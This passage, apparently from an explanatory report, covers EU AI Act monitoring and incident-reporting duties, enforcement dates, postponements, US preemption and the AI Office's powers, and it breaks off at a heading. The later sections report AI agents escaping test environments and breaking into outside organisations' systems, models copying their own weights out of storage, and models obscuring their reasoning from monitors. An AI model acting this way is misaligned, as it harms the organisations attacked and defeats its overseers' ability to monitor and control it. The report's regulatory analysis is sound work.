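# When AI monitoring and incident-reporting duties take effect: EU enforcement dates, postponements and US federal preemption

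## What are AI monitoring duties, and how can a law be delayed or overridden?

AI monitoring duties legally require companies that supply artificial intelligence to watch how their products behave after release, and to tell a public authority when one of them contributes to serious harm. The European Union put such duties into the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), its general law on artificial intelligence. In the United States, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most advanced models to report certain incidents. It is hard to tell whether any of these laws binds a given company on a given day, because the EU set different starting dates for different parts of the AI Act and has since postponed some of those dates, and because a US federal law can displace a state one.

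Testing before release covers only the data and situations that the developer thought to include. Suppose an employer's AI tool for filtering job applications rejects highly qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity. Each rejection looks ordinary on its own, so the pattern shows up only after the tool has processed many real applications and somebody has collected the results. This hypothetical example comes from draft guidance that the European Commission, the EU's executive, published in September 2025 and that the law firm Freshfields summarised in *EU AI Act unpacked #30*.

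The European Commission, in a 2025 notice headed *AI Act*, gave early detection of risks as the first aim of incident reporting, along with accountability, quick action and public trust. Providers also have a practical reason to start monitoring before an incident. The early signs are often scattered and short-lived, and if a provider starts looking only afterwards, its own systems may already have overwritten them. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the law firm act legal, attributes this reasoning to the Commission.

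### The three EU duties

The AI Act places most of its obligations on the provider. This is the company or body that develops an AI system or model, or has someone else develop it, and markets it under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its work. In the recruitment example, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer.

Two of the three duties concern high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists its use, such as recruitment, credit scoring or border control, or because it performs a safety function in a product covered by Annex I, such as a medical device. The third duty concerns general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and are built into other companies' products. It applies only to models with systemic risk, roughly the most advanced ones.

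Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to carry out post-market monitoring. They must gather data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, from deployers or other sources, and analyse the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, which address risks such as bias, inaccuracy and vulnerability to attack. The monitoring should be proportionate to the technology and its risks. Where relevant, providers must also study how the system interacts with other AI systems. The duty does not cover law-enforcement deployers' sensitive operational data.

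No authority routinely receives this data. The provider writes a monitoring plan and keeps it in the system's technical documentation, which national regulators (the market surveillance authorities) can demand to see. The original Act required the European Commission to adopt a binding template for the plan. The amended text, reproduced on the Commission's *Article 72* page, instead requires it to issue guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Manufacturers that already run a monitoring system under EU product law, such as makers of medical devices, may add the AI Act's elements to that system instead of building a second one.

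Article 73 contains the duty to report serious incidents. In the text of the Act that the Council of the European Union published, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
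- serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider of a high-risk system must report an incident to the market surveillance authority of the member state where it occurred. It must report immediately after establishing a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is generally due no later than 15 days after the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which is roughly a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states at once. A provider that does not yet have all the facts can send an incomplete report and finish it later.

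After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could compromise a later inquiry into the causes. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures and must notify the Commission of the incident immediately.

The Commission's draft guidance gave "indirectly" a broad meaning, according to Freshfields, so an AI tool that misreads a scan has contributed to the harm even if a doctor made the final diagnosis. But the draft would have made violations of fundamental rights reportable only if they were serious and affected many people. On that reading, a provider would have to report the systematic exclusion of a group of applicants, but not the unfair rejection of one. The reporting duty therefore depends heavily on the monitoring duty, since a provider that does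 not collect results across many applicants is unlikely to notice such a violation. Under the draft, a deployer that discovers a serious incident would also be expected to inform the provider within 24 hours, and to take over the provider's reporting duties if it cannot reach the provider.

Article 73 has exceptions to prevent double reporting. A company whose medical device contains high-risk AI reports only fundamental-rights infringements under the AI Act, because device law already covers injuries. The same limit applies to providers of Annex III systems if another EU law imposes equivalent reporting duties on them. Some high-risk systems come under the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models. An amendment in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) requires their providers to report to that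 office instead of a national authority. A typical case would be a recruitment tool that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

The third duty, in Article 55(1)(c), requires providers of models with systemic risk to track, document and report relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. They must report to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities "without undue delay", which the Act does not define in days.

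The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) commits developers of general-purpose AI who sign it to the deadlines in the right-hand column below, except in exceptional circumstances. The Commission released the Code on 10 July 2025, and signing is voluntary. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described its safety chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

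| Event | High-risk systems (Article 73) | Models with systemic risk (Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days | no separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | no separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |

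The five-day category covers cyberattacks and the loss of model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model), including when a model copies its own weights out of secure storage. The Act's own list of serious incidents has no equivalent category.

The reporting period under Article 73 starts when the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, while under the Code it starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, which could be much later. Attackers who use a general-purpose model to break into a power company, for example, are unlikely to tell the model's developer. To reduce this delay, the Code's signatories agree to review police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, and to make it easier for users and downstream companies to report incidents to them.

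The first report under the Code covers the dates, the harm, the victims, the chain of events, the model's role and the signatory's response. An analysis of root causes can follow. The signatory sends an update at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. It keeps the records for at least five years.

A developer that misses a deadline in the Code has not automatically broken the law. The Act lets providers rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but according to the preamble of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, such codes have limited legal effect and create no presumption of conformity. A company that refuses to sign must still submit its reports without undue delay and show the Commission another adequate way of complying. In practice, the Code's deadlines seem likely to become the standard for signatories and non-signatories,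 since no other official figure defines "undue".

### Four dates for one duty

News reports and even legal databases tend to give a date when a law "comes into force" without specifying what kind of date it is. For instance, the *Article 73* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu has the line "Comes into force 2 August 2026". The original Act scheduled the article to start applying on that date, by which time it had already been in force for two years.

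The dates for a single duty can be far apart, as they are for the duty to report incidents involving models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* gives the dates when this duty applies, when it can be enforced and when it covers older models.

- 1 August 2024 was the date of entry into force. The AI Act became part of EU law on the twentieth day after its publication. No developer had to report anything yet.
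- 2 August 2025 was the application date. From then on the duty bound providers of newly released models. The Commission expected them to collaborate informally with the AI Office's technical staff, but it could not yet fine them.
- 2 August 2026 was the enforcement date. From then on the Commission could enforce the duty, including with fines.
- 2 August 2027 is the end of the transitional exemption for older models. Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until this day to comply.

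The same article of a law can start to apply to two companies at different times. If one model with systemic risk was released in June 2025 and another in September 2025, and each contributed to a death in October 2025, only the provider of the September model would have to report it, and that provider could not yet be fined for failing to do so. If the same thing happened in October 2026, the provider of the September model could be fined for not reporting, while the provider of the June model would still have ten months before its duty began.

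The gap between application and enforcement comes from how Article 113 sets the timetable. The chapters on general-purpose models and penalties began to apply 12 months after entry into force, except for Article 101, which covers fines for providers of these models and followed the general date of 24 months. An enforcement date is thus often the application date of a different article, and a reader who looks up only the article containing the duty will miss it.

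For high-risk systems, the transitional exemption has no end date in most cases. Article 111 exempts systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply, until their design changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed significantly.

A legislature can delay a duty while leaving the law in force, by moving the application date, the enforcement date or the end of an exemption. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, did this in July 2026 with Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, commonly called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the main high-risk requirements were due to apply. It moved their application date to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028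 for others, but did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

### How federal law displaces state law in the United States

Congress and US state legislatures often pass laws on the same subjects. The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" notwithstanding any state law to the contrary, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) explains. The clause also binds the judges of every state, according to the text reproduced in Hunton's *Federal Preemption of State Law*, so a California judge who finds that a California statute conflicts with a valid federal one must apply the federal one. Lawyers call this displacement of state law "preemption". When its extent is in dispute, courts look above all to what Congress intended.

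To tell the varieties apart, suppose a state requires AI developers to report serious incidents to a state office within ten days, and the office publishes the reports.

Express preemption is the simplest case. If Congress passed a statute barring states from requiring AI developers to report incidents, a state could no longer enforce a law that imposed this requirement. Any remaining dispute would be about exactly what the federal wording covers.

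Congress can also displace a state law without mentioning it, and courts then have to infer whether it has done so. One form of this is conflict preemption, which arises when a company cannot obey both laws, for example because a federal statute forbids disclosing the details that the state demands. It also arises when a company can obey both but the state law would undermine the federal goal, which a one-page guide from Duke University (2022) calls obstacle preemption. If Congress had set up a confidential federal reporting channel so that companies would speak frankly, a state office that published the same reports might well count as an obstacle.

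Field preemption is broader because it does not require a conflict between particular rules. It applies when Congress shows an intent to regulate an entire field, either through legislation so complete that it leaves no room for state additions or through a dominant federal interest in the subject. Our invented state law would then be preempted even if it matched the federal rules word for word.

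A federal statute can also displace some state rules and spare others. Suppose Congress sets a national reporting deadline of 15 days. If that deadline is a floor, states may set stricter deadlines but not looser ones, so the ten-day rule stays in force and a neighbouring state's 30-day rule is displaced. If it is a ceiling, states may not set stricter deadlines, so the ten-day rule is displaced. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* lists interference with a federal "regulatory ceiling" as one way a state law can conflict with federal law. Congress can create a floor by adding a savings clause, which preserves certain categories of state law. Duke University cautions that the effect of such a clause depends greatly on its wording.

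A moratorium bans states from making or enforcing certain laws for a fixed number of years. Legally, it is express preemption with an end date. It need not replace the state rules with federal ones, so a developer might owe no incident report to any American authority while it lasts. A ban on enforcement does not repeal the state statute, so the state could begin enforcing it once the ban expires, unless Congress provides otherwise. For a company, the effect would be much like that of the EU's July 2026 postponement, except that Congress, rather than the legislature that passed the law, would have moved the date.

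## When did the AI Office gain its enforcement powers, and what are they?

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, one year after the duties took effect for providers of new models. It also began supervising certain AI systems that day, under rules the Digital Omnibus on AI had rewritten a week earlier.

The European Commission formally holds the powers over models, and the AI Office does the work on its behalf. Article 88 gives the Commission the exclusive right to enforce the Act's chapter on these models, according to an overview by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI. A national regulator that suspects a breach can only ask the Commission to act. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) contrasts this arrangement with EU data protection law, which 27 national authorities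 have enforced slowly and unevenly.

The Commission's investigatory powers in Chapter IX and its power to fine both took effect on the Act's general application date, so it could neither investigate formally nor impose fines during the first year.

### The year without powers

From 2 August 2025, the provider of a new model with systemic risk had to notify the Commission of it, assess and reduce its risks, and report serious incidents. The provider had to give notice within two weeks of the model meeting the legal threshold, or of learning that it would. The Act presumes that a model meets the threshold once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). If a provider ignored these duties, the AI Office could do little more than try to persuade it to comply.

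The office spent the year receiving information from providers and holding "technical compliance dialogues" with them, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. These discussions were meant to improve how providers assess and mitigate systemic risks. The Code of Practice served as a standard for comparison, since most of the relevant providers had signed it. Christoph lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories and Meta as the most prominent company that did not sign.

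The Commission also used its future powers as an incentive to sign the Code, so they probably had some influence before it gained them. It promised to focus on whether signatories kept to the Code and to trust them more, while companies that had not signed could expect more requests for information.

The dialogues continued after August 2026. The Commission still calls them the AI Office's first tool of choice and expects them to intensify, reserving the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. The law firm WSGR found it difficult to predict how often the office would use those powers, and noted that the European Data Protection Board and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights had both called for strong enforcement.

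The transitional exemption for models released before 2 August 2025, which lasts until 2 August 2027, applies to individual models, not companies. A company may therefore have to report incidents involving its newer model but not its older one. WSGR advises providers to determine which of their models the AI Office can already act on and to record their reasoning. Developers replace their leading models quickly, so the 2027 date will mostly matter for older models still used in other companies' products.

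### Can the Commission punish a breach from that year?

Suppose a company released a model with systemic risk in September 2025, learned in January 2026 that the model had contributed to a death, and did not report it until March. The report was late, but the breach was over before the Commission had the power to fine. The Act does not expressly settle whether the Commission can fine the company now.

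The wording could allow a fine. The duty was binding in January 2026, and Article 101 covers providers that "infringed the relevant provisions", without specifying when the infringement must have happened. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the procedural rules for these cases, allows a fine within five years of the conduct and has no exception for conduct before August 2026. On this reading, the Commission would have until March 2031.

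The company would have a serious defence, though. Article 49 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits a heavier penalty than the one that applied at the time of the offence, and EU courts have applied the same principle to competition fines. Article 101 did not apply in January 2026, so the company could argue that the maximum fine at the time was zero. The Commission could reply that both the duty and the fine were published in the Act in 2024, so companies had notice of them. The five-year rule does not help the Commission much, because a limitation period limits how late a fine can be imposed and does not determine whether the conduct was punishable.

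Legal commentary also leaves open whether the Commission can fine a breach that ended before August 2026. The Future of Life Institute describes the year as an "adjustment period" before the Commission can start using its powers, and WSGR describes the duties as "backed by" those powers from August 2026. Both statements concern when the Commission can act and are compatible with either answer. Until the Court of Justice rules, such a fine looks possible but legally risky.

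A breach that continued past 2 August 2026 is much easier to punish. If the company in the example had never filed its report, it would still be in breach today, and the Commission could fine it at least for the period since then. The same applies to a provider that never wrote its technical documentation. The five-year limitation period for a continuing breach starts only when the breach ends.

The Commission can probably also ask about the first year, because it may request any information it needs to assess compliance. A false answer given today would be a new breach, regardless of the status of any breach from that year.

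### Requests for information

An investigation is likely to begin with a request for information. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission may demand the documentation that a provider must draw up under Articles 53 and 55, and any other information needed to assess compliance. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to document serious incidents, so the AI Office can ask for those records and compare them with the reports it has received.

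Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline and the fines for a wrong, incomplete or misleading answer. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before sending a request. The provider can let its lawyers reply but remains fully responsible for what they send. It may also ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline. The office had used its power to make these requests by the end of August 2026, according to the news site Forkast.

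Several groups can prompt the office to look into a model:

- National market surveillance authorities can ask the Commission to use its powers when they need help with their own cases.
- Companies that build AI systems on somebody else's model can complain about the model's provider, through a channel described on the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) page.
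- People who work with a provider can report violations confidentially through a whistleblower tool.
- The scientific panel, a body of 60 independent experts, can send a "qualified alert" about a dangerous model if a simple majority of its members agree. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers.

### Evaluations and access to the model

If the documents do not settle whether a provider complies, the AI Office can test the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives one other ground for an evaluation, which is to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. In that case, the office does not first have to find the provider's information insufficient. Before any evaluation, it must consult the AI Board, where the member states are represented.

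Article 92 mentions access through an API (the interface through which software sends queries to a model) and access to source code. The implementing regulation also lets the Commission demand the model's weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while it runs. The Commission may ask for every level of access the provider's own employees have. It can also set minimum speeds so that a provider cannot obstruct a test by answering too slowly.

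The Commission may require the provider to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do, because the provider could otherwise see the test questions and adjust its model to them. These rules entered into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the powers they govern took effect.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to run an evaluation. When it checks their independence, it must consider shared ownership or staff, and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object in writing to a particular expert. These checks could be difficult in practice, since Christoph says very few independent people are qualified to assess frontier models. Many of them have presumably worked for a developer, but the regulation does not automatically exclude people who have.

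### Measures, withdrawal and binding commitments

The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists what the Commission may request from a provider "where necessary and appropriate":

- measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright, cooperation and the appointment of an EU representative;
- measures to reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it;
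- restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model.

The word "request" is misleading, because a provider that fails to comply can be liable to a fine.

The first item omits Article 55, which contains the duty to report serious incidents. Read literally, that item does not let the Commission make a provider start reporting. The Commission can still ask for the incident records under Article 91 and fine the provider for the breach. It could also restrict the model if that were necessary and appropriate, but this would usually be out of proportion to a late report. Christoph and the Future of Life Institute both describe the power as if it covered a provider's obligations in general, so the omission may have little effect in practice.

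A provider of a model with systemic risk can avoid formal measures by offering commitments to mitigate that risk during a structured dialogue. The Commission can make these commitments legally binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where companies often end an investigation by offering to change their behaviour, without any finding that they broke the law. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can reopen closed proceedings if the provider breaks its commitments or supplied misleading information, or if the model's risks change significantly.

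An evaluation followed by a dialogue could take months. For urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. To do this, the Commission needs a prima facie finding (one that looks justified at first sight) of an infringement, and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. Articles 91 to 93 do not mention interim measures, so a provider might well challenge the Commission's authority to create this power in an implementing regulation.

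### Fines for providers of models

According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This maximum applies to any provider that intentionally or negligently breaks a duty in the Act, ignores a request for information, gives a wrong or misleading answer, refuses a measure or denies access to its model.

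Some commentary gives a lower maximum fine for failing to supply information or access. Christoph, for example, puts it at 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, but Article 101 contains no such tier. The figures match Article 99(5), which covers false or misleading information given to national authorities and to the bodies that certify AI systems. The law firm Steptoe's guide, *EU AI Act Decoded*, correctly shows the two articles separately. A provider that relied on the lower figure would underestimate its maximum fine by a factor of two or three.

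The maximum fine is €15 million for companies with an annual turnover of up to €500 million, and 3% of turnover for larger companies. A start-up with a turnover of €20 million could therefore be fined up to €15 million, or three-quarters of a year's revenue, whereas 3% would be only €600,000. For a company with a turnover of €300 billion, the maximum is €9 billion. Christoph calculates that Alphabet, Google's parent company, could face a little more than that.

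Actual fines may be far lower than the maximum. The Commission must keep the fine proportionate and consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, as well as commitments the provider has made under the Code of Practice or Article 93. These requirements should protect a start-up from a ruinous fine for a small mistake, although Article 101 does not give small companies a lower cap.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The provider can see the documents behind the findings, with business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and experts can normally see the full versions if they agree not to share them. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

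Requests for information, invitations to a structured dialogue and other investigative steps restart the five-year limitation period. The Commission must still impose any fine within ten years, not counting any time its decision is before the Court.

### The powers over AI systems

A general-purpose model is a component of an AI system, which is the product people use, such as a chatbot or a recruitment tool. The Digital Omnibus on AI made the AI Office the only supervisor of two groups of AI systems.

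One group consists of systems built on a general-purpose model by the company that developed the model, or by another company in the same corporate group. If a model developer sells its own recruitment tool, the AI Office supervises the tool. If an unrelated software company builds an identical tool on the same model, a national authority does. The rules that the European Union adopted in July 2026 leave some systems in this group to national authorities:

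- systems related to products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices;
- systems used in critical infrastructure;
- certain systems provided by law-enforcement authorities, border authorities and financial institutions;
- systems used in the administration of justice.

The other group is AI systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services. The four exceptions do not apply to this group. In both groups, the AI Office supervises a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's corporate group. An employer that buys the developer's recruitment tool therefore still answers to its national authority. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees systems used by the EU's own institutions.

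The AI Office can already use these powers, although the main high-risk requirements will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reports that enforcement of the bans on harmful AI practices and of the new transparency rules began on 2 August 2026. The AI Office enforces these bans and rules for the systems described above.

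#### Inspections

The AI Office can ask a company for information about a system through a simple request or a formal decision. The company may decline to answer a simple request, but any answer it gives must be correct. It has to answer if the office issues a formal decision.

The office can also inspect companies remotely or in person, a power Articles 91 to 93 do not give it for models. Its officials may enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms or files for as long as the inspection requires. They must inform the national authority beforehand, and if the company resists, that authority must help them, with the police if necessary.

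Where national law requires a judge's permission for an inspection, the judge checks only whether the planned measures are arbitrary or excessive, and cannot question whether the inspection is necessary or demand the AI Office's case file. Another new power lets the office order a company to give access to a system and explain how it works. This may matter more than the right to enter premises when a company keeps its engineers and servers in the United States. The office can also order companies to preserve data, such as logs that would otherwise be lost before anyone could examine them.

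#### Commitments, fines and daily penalties

Once the AI Office has opened an investigation, a company can offer commitments to ensure that it complies. The office can make them binding and close the case. It can reopen the case if the facts change materially, the company breaks its commitments or the decision rested on misleading information. If the office considers the commitments inadequate, it must reject them and give reasons. Unlike commitments under Article 93, these can concern any relevant rule in the Act and do not have to address a systemic risk.

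Fines for systems follow Article 99, which does distinguish between types of breach. It also caps small companies' fines at the lower of the percentage and the fixed amount. The Omnibus extended this rule to somewhat larger "small mid-cap" companies, except for fines over prohibited practices. The table applies the caps to the start-up and the large company from the earlier example, assuming the start-up meets the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise.

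| Breach involving an AI system | General cap | Start-up, €20 million turnover | Large company, €300 billion turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice | 7% or €35 million | €1.4 million | €21 billion |
| Other breach, including defying an information order | 3% or €15 million | €600,000 | €9 billion |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | 1% or €7.5 million | €200,000 | €3 billion |

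An ordinary breach involving the start-up's model therefore carries a maximum fine 25 times higher than one involving its chatbot.

The AI Office can add a daily penalty to force a company to submit to an investigation or inspection, answer an information order, take corrective action or honour its commitments. The daily limit is 5% of either the company's average daily income or its worldwide annual turnover in the previous year. The more sensible reading is 5% of average daily turnover, which would be about €2,700 a day for the start-up and €41 million for the large company, although the wording taken literally could allow 5% of a whole year's turnover every day. Article 101 refers to periodic penalty payments on models but sets no rate for them, so it is doubtful whether the Commission can impose them.

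The AI Office has five years after an infringement to impose a fine or daily penalty, and five years after the decision becomes final to collect it. If the infringement continues or recurs, the first five-year period starts when the infringement ends. The office must publish its decisions on commitments and breaches, including the names of the companies and any penalties.

#### The four-month deadline

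National authorities lose control over these systems, but they can still ask the AI Office to act. An authority must have "well-founded and sufficient reasons" to suspect a breach, and its request must name the company and describe the facts. The office then has four months to say whether it will use its powers and, if not, why. If it goes ahead, it must keep the authority informed of major developments.

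This deadline covers only the reply. An investigation can take much longer, and the rules give the authority no way to take over the case if the AI Office declines. The AI Office must also notify the relevant national authority before it restricts a system or removes it from that country's market.

### Staff and budget

The AI Office employed more than 140 people in 2026, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technological sovereignty, gave these figures to a member of the European Parliament who had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. Virkkunen said most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

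AP reported just before enforcement began that the office was expanding by 38 people. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*, reported an earlier Commission plan to hire 53 people for the centralised supervision of AI systems and a related testing scheme. It is unclear how far the two figures overlap.

The think tank Pour Demain judged the office's projected staff and budget inadequate. According to Christoph, it recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. That is about four times the size of the safety unit in 2026, though lawyers and other staff elsewhere in the office presumably help supervise models too. Christoph warned that the office's new responsibility for AI systems would add to the strain.

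The budget also looks small next to that of the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models but does not regulate them. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* put the AI Office's funding at €46.5 million, while the British institute started with £100 million. These figures are totals and may not cover the same period, so they are a poor guide to what each body can spend in a year. Transformer also reported that at least two members of the AI Office moved to the institute in 2025.

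The EU legislature used the Digital Omnibus on AI to respond to the shortage. A new paragraph in Article 64 requires that the AI Office receive "adequate resources" to enforce the Act, and the preamble calls for enough permanent staff with technical expertise. Neither passage includes a number, and both leave the EU's normal budget procedure unchanged, so the office's resources still depend on budget negotiations. The office can recover the costs of supervising an AI system from a company that has broken the rules, but the fines it imposes over AI systems go into the EU's general budget.

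## What has the AI Office done with its powers since August 2026?

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its powers, and asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details in the autumn. By early December, the Commission had announced no formal proceedings, model evaluations or fines. Much of the Office's attention has gone to incidents in which the two companies' models broke into outside organisations' systems during tests, but it is disputed whether the AI Act covers such tests.

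### The requests of August 2026

Sources disagree about when the AI Office sent its first requests. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August, while Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, gives 29 August. The earlier date is very likely right, because Mätzler's company represents model providers in the EU and saw the AI Office's approach at first hand. Official letters are also unlikely to have gone out on 29 August, which was a Saturday. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post that Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen published that weekend. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) quotes the post.

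The AI Office sent one set of requests, on safety and security, to developers of the most advanced models. It asked how they protect their models and monitor their use after release, and whether independent outsiders evaluate the models. The Commission did not publish the recipients' names.

The other set of requests covered training data and copyright. According to Mondaq, it went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training content nor joined the AI Office's informal dialogues. These companies had to supply the summaries and explain how they comply with EU copyright law. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) and other news reports give "more than 30" as the figure for all the requests, so it is unclear how many companies received each set. Some may have received both kinds of question, since Mätzler describes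 the questions on Article 55, which includes the incident-reporting duty, as an addition for providers of models with systemic risk.

Providers must answer the AI Office's letters, even though they are titled "Simple request for information". Under Article 91, which governs requests about models, the provider "shall supply the information requested", according to the text reproduced by the European Commission, and can be fined if it does not. A company may decline a simple request about an AI system, where only a formal decision obliges it to reply, but Article 91 makes no such distinction. Before August, Virkkunen had also told a member of the European Parliament that such requests would "become mandatory", Agence Europe reported.

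The distinction still matters for a company that sells both a model and a chatbot built on it. If the AI Office sends it a simple request about both, the company must answer the questions about the model but can refuse those about the chatbot until the office issues a decision. The distinction may also affect access to the courts, because companies can usually challenge a binding European Commission decision directly, whereas a provider that objects to a request under Article 91 might have to refuse it and contest the resulting fine. The Commission's implementing regulation does provide for a formal decision when the Commission demands access to a model for an evaluation.

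### The test incidents of summer 2026

In mid-July 2026, an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks with little human direction) left OpenAI's closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The agent ran on two OpenAI models. OpenAI called the event an unprecedented security incident, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had entered three organisations' systems without authorisation during cybersecurity tests.

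The Commission was already in contact with OpenAI and Anthropic when the Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, complained that Europe had responded to the OpenAI incident with "silence". Officials said on 31 July that each company had told them about its incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express article *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. One official left open whether the Commission would follow up more formally.

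These early briefings do not show that the companies met any reporting duty they had, because the officials did not say how soon the companies contacted them after learning that their models were involved.

In a speech on 9 October, Virkkunen mentioned such incidents involving Google DeepMind, Meta and independent model evaluators, as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The agents' targets included companies and websites in Europe, Australia and the United States.

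### The questions in autumn 2026

By September, the Commission's tone had hardened. A spokesman said it was high time for providers to put their affairs in order and get their most advanced models under control, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The Commission was also building its own secure test environments so that it would not have to rely only on what developers told it. Mätzler adds that the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. These preparations would make it easier to evaluate a model under Article 92.

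The European Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel on 9 October to discuss loss of control over models, how well people can monitor them, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build more capable AI. The experts warned that leading developers were investing in ever more powerful models without adequate security and safety practices, and that many incidents might be going unreported. This account comes from Euronews, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). If the experts are right about unreported incidents, the AI Office cannot rely on incident reports alone.

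At the same meeting, Virkkunen said that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one question was whether the companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. Virkkunen spoke about the requests again in Dublin on 14 October, without naming any company. Euronews reported the same day that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, and that the AI Office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient.

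The October reports probably identified the recipients of the August requests rather than a new round of requests. Virkkunen listed the same subjects as in August and, on 9 October, spoke of the requests as already sent. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* also notes that the Commission had previously withheld the names. Punto Informatico instead reports that the AI Office sent the requests after the panel advised it to, but that order is hard to reconcile with Virkkunen's remarks at the meeting.

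In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. It wanted to know how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a report on these questions by the news site Rapporteur, which cited a Commission spokesperson.

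It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Developers often supervise a model partly by reading the reasoning it writes out as it works. If a model leaves important steps out of that text, or reasons in a form people cannot read, its developer may miss the signs of an incident. The company could then meet every reporting deadline and still report very little, because the deadlines start only once it notices an incident.

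### Does the AI Act cover a model under internal test?

In April 2025, lawyers were already debating how far the Act applies during development. *Applicability of EU's AI rulebook raises string of thorny questions* (Bertuzzi, 2025) listed this among the unresolved questions. The incidents have made it a practical problem for the AI Office.

#### The case against

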